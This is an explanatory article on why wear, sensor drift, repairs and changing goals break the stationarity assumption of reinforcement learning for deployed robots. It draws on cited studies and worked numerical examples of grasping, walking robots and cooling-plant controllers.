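# Wear, drift and changing surroundings in robot reinforcement learning: why months of deployment break the stationarity assumption

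## What does reinforcement learning assume stays the same?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward, without being told the correct action for each situation. Roboticists use it to train robot arms to grasp and legged robots to walk. They commonly train the robot first, then deploy it with the learned behaviour fixed.

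Suppose a robot arm lifts objects out of a bin with two rubber-padded fingers, and the pads wear smooth over thousands of grasps. The camera image of the bin looks the same and the software sends the same command for the same object, but the object slips out more often. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review by engineers of their own robot projects, reports a real case in which degrading fingers reduced the performance of their best grasping program by a consistent 5% in as little as 800 grasps on one robot. The engineers also mention that a learned walking behaviour can stop working after a few weeks. Both reports come from practice rather than controlled tests, but they describe changes that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not account for.

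### The standard model

That mathematics starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states s (where the arm is, where the object lies);
- a set of actions a (close the fingers this hard, at this angle);
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a), here perhaps 1 for a successful lift and 0 otherwise;
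- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward k steps away count only γᵏ as much as one now.

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives the robot an effective planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action; in modern robots it is usually a neural network. A value function estimates the discounted reward still to come, either from a state, V(s), or from a state and a first action, Q(s, a). For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties these values together:

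Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes and assuming the best choices from then on. Anyone who knows Q can act well by picking the action with the highest value.

A robot does not know P, so it has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects the estimate after every attempt:

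Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the value this one attempt suggested and the robot's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, explains that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. As α shrinks, later experience changes the estimate less than earlier experience did, which makes sense only if the true values stay the same.

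Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn from experience that an earlier policy gathered, provided that policy tried everything often enough. Engineers therefore store past attempts as (s, a, r, s′) records in a replay buffer, which the algorithm samples repeatedly. On a real arm, where each grasp takes time and money, this saves a lot of both. On-policy methods, such as policy gradients, which adjust the policy's parameters directly to favour actions that led to higher reward, learn only from the current policy's experience. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that for such methods every update makes the earlier data stale, even if the world has not changed. Off-policy learning avoids that kind of staleness, but it still assumes that a grasp recorded in January is evidence of how the robot's fingers behave in June.

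### Stationarity, and what replaces it

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) names three key assumptions of the MDP: the agent can see the full state, the Markov property holds, and the environment is stationary. Formally, stationarity means that for every time t

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = P(s′ | s, a),

and likewise that the reward for a given state and action does not depend on t. This is easy to confuse with predictability. Kaelbling and colleagues expect the same action in the same state to turn out differently on different occasions; what they hold constant is the *probabilities*. An arm that drops one object in ten is perfectly stationary, as long as it is still one in ten next spring.

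In a footnote, they concede that the assumption "may be disappointing", since coping with a changing environment is one of the reasons to build a learning system. They add that many of the algorithms work when the environment changes slowly, though there was little theory to explain why. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, still lists just two conditions on the environment behind the convergence results, bounded rewards and "Stationary P and R".

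Dropping the assumption takes one subscript. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the dynamics and reward depend on the moment of decision, Pₜ and Rₜ, and the value of an action under a given policy becomes

Qₜ(s, a) = Rₜ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

The last term causes the problem, because the value of an action today depends on how the robot will behave tomorrow, and nobody has data from tomorrow. The optimal policy can also change. A stationary MDP with discounting has at least one fixed policy that remains optimal, but when P and R change, the best policy generally changes too.

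Adding time to the state makes the process formally stationary again. Lecarpentier and Rachelson acknowledge that this works when the agent can restart the same process repeatedly, as in a simulator. It helps little when the agent goes through the process only once, as a deployed robot does, because the agent cannot return to an earlier time to try a different action.

How far has the environment moved in total? Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt from recent history with their parameters fixed, use a sum that theorists call a variation budget:

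B = Σₜ ( ‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖ + ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖ )

They also let the observation channel and the meaning of actions drift. Both matter for hardware because a camera can slip on its mount, and a worn motor can deliver less torque for the same command. The budget B is useful but crude. A gearbox that loosens evenly over a year and a finger that bends in one afternoon can use up the same B, but they call for different responses.

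### Kinds of drift

Drift here means any change over time in dynamics, rewards or observations. The pad that wears smooth is *gradual* drift. Lecarpentier and Rachelson make "gradual" exact by capping the speed of change: for any two times t and u,

W₁(Pₜ, Pᵤ) ≤ Lₚ |t − u| and |rₜ − rᵤ| ≤ Lᵣ |t − u|.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other. The reward for a single transition is r. An engineer who knows the constants can bound today's error in a model that was correct yesterday.

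*Sudden* drift has no such margin. The usual notation is a list of changepoints T₁, T₂ and so on, where the dynamics change at each changepoint and are otherwise stationary. Padakandla and *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) both use this notation. Examples of sudden drift include a gear tooth chipping and a technician fitting a new finger.

*Cyclic* drift comes back. Daylight does, and so, more or less, does maintenance: Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, simulate equipment that degrades in small random steps up to a limit and then jumps back to its starting condition, as if someone had repaired it. (Terms vary between fields. In research on data streams, as Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, use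 the words, "gradual" drift is a slow handover during which old and new conditions overlap, while a slide through intermediate stages is "incremental". Here "gradual" covers both.)

The distinction matters because each pattern of change calls for a different kind of memory. Run and Ding match sudden change with short memory and deliberate forgetting, gradual change with averages that favour recent data, and recurring change with long memory plus a way to find the right old episode. A working robot faces all three at once. Its pads wear slowly, someone swaps them, and the cycle begins again, but the robot never returns to quite the same state because its gearbox is now a year older.

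A separate question is whether drift changes the right answer or only the inputs. Cossu and colleagues call it virtual drift when new kinds of input appear but every old input keeps its correct label, and real drift when the same input now needs a different label. They study classification, but the distinction also applies to reinforcement learning. A new product in the bin is virtual drift, because the best grip for the old products hasn't changed. A frozen policy, whose parameters stay fixed after deployment, can still fail on the new product because it hasn't practised on it. It is also likely to fail when a rare input becomes common, which they call zoom-in drift. This could happen if a policy trained mostly on daytime images began to receive many night-time ones.

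Worn gripper pads can produce real drift. Suppose that with fresh pads a light grip holds 90% of objects and a firm grip holds 80%, because squeezing hard makes some of them slip out. With worn pads, the light grip might hold 50% and the firm grip 75%. The best action has then changed from a light grip to a firm one, even though the camera image is the same.

In robotics, unlike classification, the dynamics can change and lower performance without changing which action is best. Suppose wear instead cuts the two figures to 70% and 60%. Performance is down by 20 points, but the light grip is still the better one, so recovering the loss would take new pads rather than more retraining between these two grips. In reinforcement learning, the inputs also shift whenever the policy does, because different actions lead to different states, so a change in the camera images does not by itself show that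 anything has worn.

### Wear as a hidden part of the state

The same robot can also be described without any change in the laws of its environment. Smooth rubber would have slipped as easily in January as it does in June, but in January the pads had not yet worn smooth. If the state included the pads' friction, the probabilities given that fuller state would be the same all year. On this view, wear is a hidden, slowly changing part of the state, and the problem is stationary but partially observable.

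Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, write the dynamics as p(s′ | s, a; z) and the reward as r(s, a; z), where z stands for the hidden conditions. z stays constant during an episode and changes between episodes according to p(z′ | z). If the robot knew z, then s and z together would form the state of an ordinary MDP, and the standard algorithms would apply. They note that every non-stationary MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent never receives the state itself, only an observation x with probability O(x | s). Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, make the converse point that data from a stationary process will look non-stationary to anyone who sees only part of it.

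*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, calls the time-indexed and hidden-state descriptions complementary. The time-indexed version matches the problem as the learning agent encounters it, and the hidden-state version makes it easier to prove that an algorithm converges. For an engineer, the more important difference is what each suggests doing.

If the change is modeled as transition and reward functions that vary over time, Pₜ and Rₜ, old data may no longer be reliable. The natural remedies are to weight recent experience more heavily, to restart learning after detecting a change, or, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson do, to plan for the worst drift possible given a limit on how fast the functions can change. If the change is modeled as a variable z, the robot needs to find the value of z. It can measure z through a friction sensor or telemetry such as motor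 current, or infer it from recent experience.

A robot can infer wear from a few grasps. Take the grip figures above (90% for the light grip on fresh pads, 50% on worn ones) and suppose the robot starts out 90% confident that its pads are fresh. Then three of five light grasps slip. Fresh pads would produce that particular sequence with probability 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081, worn pads with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pads are worn rises from 10% to about 81%, and the firm grip becomes the better choice. A policy with a memory of recent grasps can make this switch without any change to its parameters. Records from the last worn set of pads also become useful again because they show what works on worn pads, so they are worth labeling and keeping.

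The hidden-state view has serious limits when applied to wear. The calculation above assumes the pads stay the same over five grasps, but over five thousand they would wear, and the early grasps would be a misleading guide to their current condition. Xie and colleagues model z as changing independently of the robot's actions, whereas real wear comes from use, so a policy that always squeezes hard wears out the pads sooner. Wear is also irreversible, and Q-learning's guarantee requires the robot to keep revisiting every state and action indefinitely. Once wear is part of the state, the robot passes through "gearbox at 2,000 hours" and does not return to it, so the guarantee does not hold even if the problem is described as stationary. Behdin and colleagues observe that resetting or revisiting states is rarely possible in deployment, which is part of their case for treating much deployment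 as continual reinforcement learning, where the best agents never stop learning.

### Fifth on a list of nine

The best-known catalogue of what separates reinforcement learning in research from reinforcement learning in use puts the two descriptions under one heading. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, list nine difficulties:

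1. training from the fixed logs of some other controller;
2. learning on the real system from few samples;
3. large, continuous state and action spaces;
4. safety constraints that the system should never, or rarely, violate;
5. tasks that are partially observable, "alternatively viewed as non-stationary or stochastic";
6. rewards that are unspecified, multi-objective or sensitive to risk;
7. operators who want policies they can understand;
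8. decisions at the speed of the control loop;
9. long or unknown delays in actuators, sensors or rewards.

This challenge is also fifth in the longer 2020 study, which also tests simulated versions of the challenges. Most of the examples are mechanical, such as wear on motors and joints or build-up in pipes, which a physical system usually can't measure. The 2020 study adds the example of sensors that may be failing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that this missing information can look to the learner like non-stationarity, as when a pump slowly loses efficiency, or like randomness, as when each of several robots behaves a little differently. The same worn joint can therefore look like drift in one arm's log and like noise in the pooled log of twenty arms.

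The nine challenges also interact. In discussing the first, the 2019 paper has each new policy learn from the logs of its predecessors, and a footnote accepts any mix of previous experience as training data. The fifth challenge weakens the case for using such a mix on hardware that ages, because the robot changes enough over time that its logs effectively come from several different machines.

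## What changes on a robot over weeks and months?

A robot changes on several time scales at once. Its gearbox grease warms within minutes, its battery runs down over a day, its rubber parts wear over weeks, and its gears may last for years. A repair can undo months of change in an hour. In the table, "reasoning" marks effects that follow from how the hardware works but are not backed by measurements.

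| Time scale | Change | What it alters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Gearbox grease warms, so friction falls | Dynamics | Measured on industrial arms |
| Minutes to hours | Motors overheat and shut down | Dynamics | Measured on a small walking robot |
| Moments, at any time | Supply voltage dips | Observations and commands | Measured on the same robot |
| A day | Daylight changes; the battery runs down | Observations; dynamics | Reasoning |
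| Days to months | Finger pads, feet and plastic gears wear | Dynamics, sometimes reward | Reported by robot builders |
| Weeks to months | Gear teeth loosen; camera mounts slip | Dynamics and observations | Reasoning |
| Months to years | Heat exchangers foul; sensors drift | Dynamics; observations | Reported from cooling plants |
| At once | Cleaning, repair, recalibration | Any of them | Reported from cooling plants |
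| At any time | Operators change what they want | Reward or constraints | Reported from cooling plants |

### Within a day

Friction in a robot's joint heats the grease in the gearbox, which thins the grease and so reduces the friction. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, measured how quickly the grease warms in a gearbox that represents the base joint of a heavy industrial robot. At a constant motor speed, it warmed from about 20 °C to 50 °C, fastest in the first four minutes or so and then at a steady rate. Earlier work they cite found that a 50 °C difference changes a joint's friction parameters by 40% to 60%. They also cite a position error of 0.441 mm at the tool of a standard industrial arm, caused by temperature changes. An error that small could matter when fitting a pin into a hole, though it hardly matters when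 picking up a box.

Whole arms behave in a similar way. For *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* (2021), researchers at the University of Brescia tested two six-joint arms of the same model on four days each. They let the arms rest for at least eight hours, then ran them for about two. A joint's friction could start 70% above the level at which it later settled. They model the friction torque as

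τ_f = τ₀ [1 + α (T − T₀)],

where τ₀ is the friction torque at the starting temperature T₀. The constant α is negative here because friction falls as the temperature T rises. Even their estimates of the arm's masses and inertias, which heat doesn't change, shifted slightly for the first hour and a half, because the fitted model did not fully account for the warming.

How much of this a policy notices depends on what it commands. Suppose a policy sets motor torque directly and asks for 5 units. With 1 unit of friction on a warm joint, 4 units remain to accelerate the arm. With 1.7 units on a cold joint, 3.3 remain, so the same action produces 17.5% less acceleration. If the policy sets target positions instead, a feedback controller inside the joint supplies most of the missing torque. The arm then arrives a little late or a little off target, and the difference stays small until the motor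 reaches its limit. (The torques are invented; only the 70% comes from the measurements.)

Motors can shut down when they overheat. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged, 3D-printed robot that learns to walk directly on hardware. In a stress test, a heavy load stalled the robot's joints while the motors kept receiving commands to push. On the cheaper version of the robot, a knee motor reached its 72 °C limit after about 30 minutes and shut down, so commands to it no longer produced torque.

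They also had very short communication failures during long learning runs. An oscilloscope showed that each failure coincided with a brief drop in supply voltage, and they concluded that a power connector was probably losing contact as the robot shook. Wiring the power directly to the control board removed the drops. During such a failure, the learning program gets no new joint readings and its commands may not arrive, so both the observations and the effects of actions change briefly.

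The Open Ant runs from a wall socket, but on a battery-powered robot the supply voltage also falls as the charge runs out, which lowers the motors' top speed. The onboard computer can change too, because its processor slows itself to stay cool, which is called thermal throttling. This delays the policy's actions, and an action that arrives 50 milliseconds late can have a different result from the same action on time. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of running large AI models on robots and other small devices, lists battery depletion and thermal throttling among the main barriers to deployment.

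Daylight mostly affects the camera image. One precaution is to stop the camera from adjusting itself. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games with a real joystick, and they fixed its camera's focus and exposure by hand to keep the images consistent. Their camera points at a lit screen, but in a room with windows, the image would get darker with the room, even though fixed exposure would prevent sudden jumps in brightness.

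### Over weeks and months

Gearbox wear is so slow that it is expensive to measure. According to *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, the established method is to run a robot continuously under high load until it fails, which takes several months or years. In *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014) studied friction at constant speed during accelerated wear tests of this sort. They found that friction varied more because of uncertain temperature and load than because of wear. Bittencourt's earlier thesis, *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, had described the two effects as about equal in size.

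So friction in a healthy arm can differ as much between a cold morning and noon as it does between a new arm and a worn one. The policy usually can't use a temperature reading to distinguish these cases because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox.

Gearbox wear can harm a learned policy more than daily warm-up does, even when it changes the robot less. A robot warms up every working day, so a few weeks of training data will include both cold and warm joints, unless the engineers discarded the cold starts. Wear takes the robot into conditions it has never been in before, so its own past data doesn't cover them.

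A robot's contact surfaces, such as its fingers and feet, wear much faster than its gears. One robot's fingers degraded after 800 grasps, or about 13 hours of work at one grasp a minute. The grippers on Google's grasping fleet also wore. Lupu and colleagues saw their robot gradually wear holes in its feet while it learned to walk, and printed flexible plastic "socks" for it. Walking on wooden fiberboard also produced fine dust, which built up and changed the friction between feet and floor. Their simulation used a fixed friction coefficient of 0.6, measured once on a tilted board, so it couldn't represent this change. They report the holes and the dust as observations and do not measure how either affected walking speed.

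Some materials age even without contact. Soft robots, which move by bending rubber or foam, are an extreme case because the material determines how they move. Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024), in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, show a foam arm that pushes an object by repeating fixed commands. Sunlight aged the foam until the same commands no longer completed the task. The arm had no feedback to correct its movements, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Chin, Majidi and Gupta also built a sturdier platform for long experiments, with soft fingers on ordinary motors, and ran it for 3.76 days without a break. During the next, longer run, a finger failed at a hinge and they replaced it.

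Gear backlash and camera slip are two common forms of slow change, though the account of them here rests on reasoning alone. Backlash is the play between gear teeth, and it grows as the teeth wear. When the motor reverses, it turns through the gap before the joint moves. A position sensor on the motor side registers this as movement, so backlash affects the observations as well as the dynamics. A camera can also slip on its mount, and a tilt of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object a metre away by about 17 mm, which is more than the width of many things a robot has to pick up. Grover and colleagues do list the gradual loss of calibration over long deployments as a barrier, which they call "long-horizon drift".

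### Cleaning, repair and recalibration

The best-described example of slow decline followed by sudden recovery comes from air conditioning. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, let a learned controller run the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. Each plant has several chillers, machines that cool water for air conditioning. Every five minutes the controller chose temperature targets, water flows and which equipment to switch on. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. In three-month trials, it alternated days with a conventional controller and used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

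Over months to years, mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat-transfer surfaces. The chiller loses capacity and efficiency, so the same settings cool less or use more energy. Cleaning the surfaces restores efficiency immediately. The dynamics therefore drift, and because the reward is based on energy use, the reward for a given setting drifts too.

The temperature sensors drifted separately from the machines. Luo and colleagues could see this by comparing sensors when only one chiller was running. All the water in the shared pipe downstream then comes from that chiller, so the sensors at the chiller outlet and in the pipe should agree. Often they didn't, and when a technician recalibrated the chiller sensors, the readings jumped even though the water hadn't changed. A controller that had learned to associate a reading of, say, 7 °C with a certain energy cost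 would now get that reading at a different true temperature. A stable bias is less of a problem, since the controller learned to compensate for some miscalibration.

Engineers also changed, several times during the trial, the software that turned the controller's choices into equipment commands. Each change can alter the effect of an action even when the machinery stays the same. The drift, together with changing weather and demand, made evaluation so slow that Luo and colleagues did not test which parts of their algorithm mattered, because every variant would have had to run long enough to encounter a fair range of conditions.

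A robot arm also changes abruptly when someone replaces its finger pads, tightens a belt or recalibrates its camera, though new pads don't reverse the wear in its gears.

### When the reward drifts

A robot that learns on the job needs something to score its attempts, and the scoring equipment can drift as well. The Open Ant gets its reward from a webcam above the floor:

rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

Here pₜ is the robot's position and uₜ is the direction it should walk, so the reward is the distance covered in that direction since the last step. If the camera slid sideways, the robot would appear to have moved. The setup includes a second marker, fixed to the ground, and measuring the robot's position relative to it should cancel most of this error. Physical Atari also reads its reward through a camera, from coded markers beside the game picture. Four more markers at the corners of the screen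 let the software find the picture wherever the camera is.

Grasping robots often have no such reference. They commonly judge success by how far the fingers closed or by comparing two camera images, and wear can make both checks unreliable. None of the work described in this section measured how often this happens, so the following examples use invented numbers.

A gripper might have a 3 mm pad on each metal finger. When it closes on nothing, the pads touch and the fingers stop 6 mm apart. The software records a success whenever they stop more than 7 mm apart. A card 2 mm thick stops them at 8 mm, and the robot gets its reward. After each pad has lost 1 mm, the same card stops the fingers at 6 mm, and the software records a failure even though the gripper is holding the card. An engineer who notices this might lower the threshold to 5 mm. That works until someone fits new pads. The empty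 gripper then stops at 6 mm again, and the software records every empty grasp as a success.

The effect of a slowly slipping camera on image comparison depends on which images the software compares. If the software compares photographs of the bin taken just before and just after each attempt, the slip does little harm, because the camera barely moves between the two. If it compares each photograph with a stored picture of an empty bin, the error grows for as long as the camera keeps slipping.

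Mislabelled attempts matter most when the mistakes depend on the action. Let p be the true success rate of a grip, n the share of successes that the software misses, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. The robot then records a success rate of

m = p(1 − n) + (1 − p) f = f + p(1 − n − f).

If n and f are the same for every grip, and together less than 1, a better grip still gets a higher score, but learning is slower because the scores are closer together. The order can change when the error rates differ between grips. In the earlier example, a light grip with worn pads held 50% of objects and a firm grip held 75%. Suppose the firm grip squeezes soft objects so thin that the software misses 40% of its successes, while it labels the light grip correctly. The firm grip then scores 45% and the light grip 50%. A robot that keeps learning from these labels will switch to the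 light grip, and its recorded success rate will rise even though it holds fewer objects.

Operators can also change what counts as good behaviour. At the cooling plants, some of the controller's limits depended on values chosen by the facility managers, which could change over time. Some limits were so tight that both the learned controller and the conventional one violated them, and the engineers revised them with the plant's supplier. Changes to the limits could suddenly alter the best permitted action, even though the energy meter still measured the same thing. Similarly, a warehouse manager might decide after a run of damaged goods that a robot's gentle handling now matters more than its speed.

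### Wear that the robot causes itself

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *passive* non-stationarity, which comes only from outside causes, from *active* non-stationarity, which results from the agent's own past actions. Foam aging in sunlight is passive, while the Open Ant wearing through its feet by walking is active. The paper calls a combination of the two *hybrid*. Motor degradation is hybrid, because a robot's motors corrode regardless of use and wear faster under vigorous use.

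The paper's example is an imaginary robot that does one job a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the job sooner and earns 10, but it wears the motors, which slightly lowers the reward for both gaits from the next day on. An algorithm that assumes its actions don't cause the change will notice the decline and adapt to it, but it will keep causing the decline by choosing to run every day, because running still earns more than walking on any given day.

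Suppose that each day of running permanently cuts both rewards by 1%. A robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from day 24 onwards. By day 48 its total reward is lower than that of a robot that always walks, and after a year it has earned about 975, while the walking robot has earned 2,920. If the owner planned to scrap the robot on a known date, the best plan would be to walk until the last 23 days and then run.

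How far ahead must an agent look to prefer walking? With a discount of γ per day, walking forever is worth 8/(1 − γ). Running today gains 2 and costs 1% of everything from tomorrow on, so walking wins if

0.01 × 8γ/(1 − γ) > 2,

which requires γ to exceed about 0.96, or an effective horizon of more than 26 days. Slower wear requires a longer horizon. If running cost only 0.1% a day, the horizon would have to exceed 251 days.

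Robot learning algorithms use far shorter horizons. At ten decisions a second, the 100-step horizon that comes with γ = 0.99 lasts only ten seconds. A reward one minute away is multiplied by 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, and a reward one hour away by about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. Both robots described above use this discount. One of the Open Ant's two learning algorithms makes a decision every 0.12 seconds, so its horizon is about 12 seconds. Javed and colleagues apply the discount at every camera frame, 30 times a second, so their agent's horizon is just over three seconds. Damage that shows up next month has practically no effect on what either agent learns to do today.

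Raising the discount factor is impractical. A 26-day horizon at ten decisions a second covers about 22 million decisions and needs a γ of roughly 0.99999996. The algorithm would have to detect how slightly one rough movement contributes to wear that appears weeks later, usually without a sensor that measures wear. It would also need experience of many worn-out robots to learn how much wear reduces later rewards. Penalizing wear immediately, for example by subtracting a penalty for high torque from the reward, is much easier, as is ruling out damaging movements altogether. However, an engineer has to estimate the penalty, and a poor estimate gives a robot that either moves too cautiously or still damages itself.

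Learning also adds wear, because a robot that is still learning tries movements at random. Lupu and colleagues cut the purely random phase at the start of training from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. They also chose larger motors than walking requires. Chandak and colleagues present a method for predicting how a policy will perform when its own actions change the system.

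### How the builders of Physical Atari removed wear

Physical Atari is a practical example of dealing with the wear a robot causes itself. Three small servo motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button, a camera records the screen, and the system costs less than $1,000. Javed and colleagues wanted it to run unattended for weeks, so from the outset they put every moving part on ball bearings, since 3D-printed plastic wears quickly when it rubs. They then ran the robot, waited for something to fail, and fixed it.

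Screws came loose first, and the builders secured them with a thread-locking compound. The plastic gears inside the servos failed next, so the builders switched to a more expensive servo with metal gears, which showed no sign of wear in tests lasting several weeks. The new servos still had a plastic horn, the piece that connects the motor to the mechanism. It broke on one robot, and switching to metal horns solved the problem.

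Once the robot stopped breaking, the joystick began to wear out. This surprised the builders, because people play with these joysticks for years. They traced the wear to the way the servos moved. Each servo has a PID controller, which sets the motor's effort from three quantities: the current distance from the target position (P), the accumulated distance over time (I), and the rate at which the distance is changing (D). The factory settings used only P, set high, so the servo jerked towards each new position. The builders lowered P, added a little D and made I large, which smoothed the movement.

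The large I setting caused a new fault. If something held a servo back, the accumulated error kept growing, and the current rose until the servo stopped working and needed a manual restart. The builders therefore added a "high-current reflex", a fast loop that checks the current in each servo. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the loop sets the servo's target to its present position and switches off the torque for one millisecond. The reflex doesn't depend on an estimate of future reward, so the agent's three-second horizon doesn't limit it.

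The agent could hardly have learned to fix the jerky movement, because it only chooses among 18 joystick actions, and the servo settings determine how roughly the robot carries out each one. With a wear penalty, the agent could at most have learned to move the joystick less often, which would have made it worse at the games.

After these changes, the robot ran for weeks with the same joystick and no sign of significant wear. One set of learning experiments took nearly 145 hours and needed no human intervention. Javed and colleagues suggest adding similar reflexes to other robots that learn. Their evidence is a repair history rather than a controlled test, and they added the reflex together with the smoother settings, so it doesn't show how much wear the reflex prevented. Even with durable parts, policies lost reward when the builders moved them to another robot of the same design.

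## Why do standard algorithms fail when the robot changes?

A frozen policy cannot respond to wear, but standard algorithms also do poorly when the robot keeps learning, because they treat all of the robot's experience as evidence for one fixed answer. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning rarely expose this weakness. Gazi and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy or the value function, has mostly succeeded in environments that change very little. One of their examples is a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its opponents could vary from race to race, but the physics of the cars stayed the same.

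### The right values move

For fixed dynamics and rewards, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, the optimal Q-function. A robot that knew its dynamics could find this solution by starting with any estimate of Q, putting it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeating with each result as the next estimate. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) explains that these estimates converge geometrically because each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Q-learning approximates this process with samples.

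When finger pads wear, the dynamics change and so does the solution. Repeated updates still pull the estimates towards the current solution, but with γ = 0.99 each round may remove only 1% of the error. If the solution moves by δ between rounds, the estimates can lag behind it by up to δ/(1 − γ), or 100 times the movement per round. This bound assumes the robot always knows its exact dynamics. A real robot also has to infer them from grasps, many of which happened before the latest wear.

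Slow change leaves some guarantees intact. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, prove that the optimal values move at most in proportion to the change in transition probabilities and costs. They also prove a weaker form of convergence for Q-learning in an environment that keeps changing, in which the estimates end up near the right values, provided the changes stay within bounds in the long run. A gearbox that warms up every morning and cools every night meets this condition, but one that keeps loosening meets it only if someone eventually repairs it.

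### Two grasps, one of which wears out

A small example shows how an algorithm can stay with an outdated answer. A robot can pick up a part with grasp A or grasp B. Grasp A relies on the finger pads, and its success rate falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0.50 over 10,000 attempts. Grasp B does not use the pads and always succeeds 75% of the time, which the robot knows. After t attempts, the true success rate of A is

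p(t) = 0.90 − 0.00004 t,

so B becomes the better grasp after 3,750 attempts.

Each attempt ends with a success (r = 1) or a failure (r = 0) and has no next state, so the Q-learning update shrinks to

Q ← Q + α (r − Q).

Suppose the step size is α = 1/n at the nth attempt, a schedule that satisfies the classic convergence conditions. The estimate is then the plain average of all outcomes so far. Because A started well, its average falls only half as fast as its true success rate, following 0.90 − 0.00002 t. It reaches 0.75 after 7,500 attempts, when A really succeeds only 60% of the time. Between attempts 3,750 and 7,500, the gap between the grasps grows from 0 to 0.15, so the delay costs

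½ × 3,750 × 0.15 ≈ 281 successful grasps.

By then, the estimate can barely move. At attempt 7,500, one more failure lowers it by 0.0001.

A constant step size works better here. With α = 0.01, the outcome from k attempts ago has weight 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ, so the data behind the estimate are on average about 100 attempts old. The pads lose only 0.004 in that time. However, the estimate never settles, because it depends on the luck of the latest few hundred attempts. Its standard error is

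√( α p(1 − p) / (2 − α) ) ≈ 0.03,

which is as large as the effect of about 750 attempts' wear. The robot will therefore sometimes choose the wrong grasp around the crossover. Those mistakes are cheap because the two grasps are then almost equally good. The table compares several step sizes, assuming that each constant-step estimate starts at 0.90.

| Step size | Average age of the data, in attempts | Standard error | Grasps lost |
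|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n (plain average) | 3,750 when the robot switches | 0.005 | 281 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 21 |
| 0.003 | 330 | 0.02 | about 6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | about 12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | about 110 |

The best step size depends on how fast the pads wear. If they wore eight times as fast, the best step size would be about four times as large. An engineer who has never worn out a set of these pads doesn't know their wear rate, and so can only guess the step size.

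These figures assume, for simplicity, that the robot sees how A would have done at every attempt, even when it uses B. This doesn't affect the plain average, because the robot uses A until it switches, but it makes the constant step sizes look better than they would on a real robot. There, a run of bad luck at attempt 2,750 could push the estimate for A below 0.75, and the robot would then get almost no new data on A to correct it. If the robot abandoned A for good 1,000 attempts too early, it would lose 20 grasps, which is still far fewer than 281.

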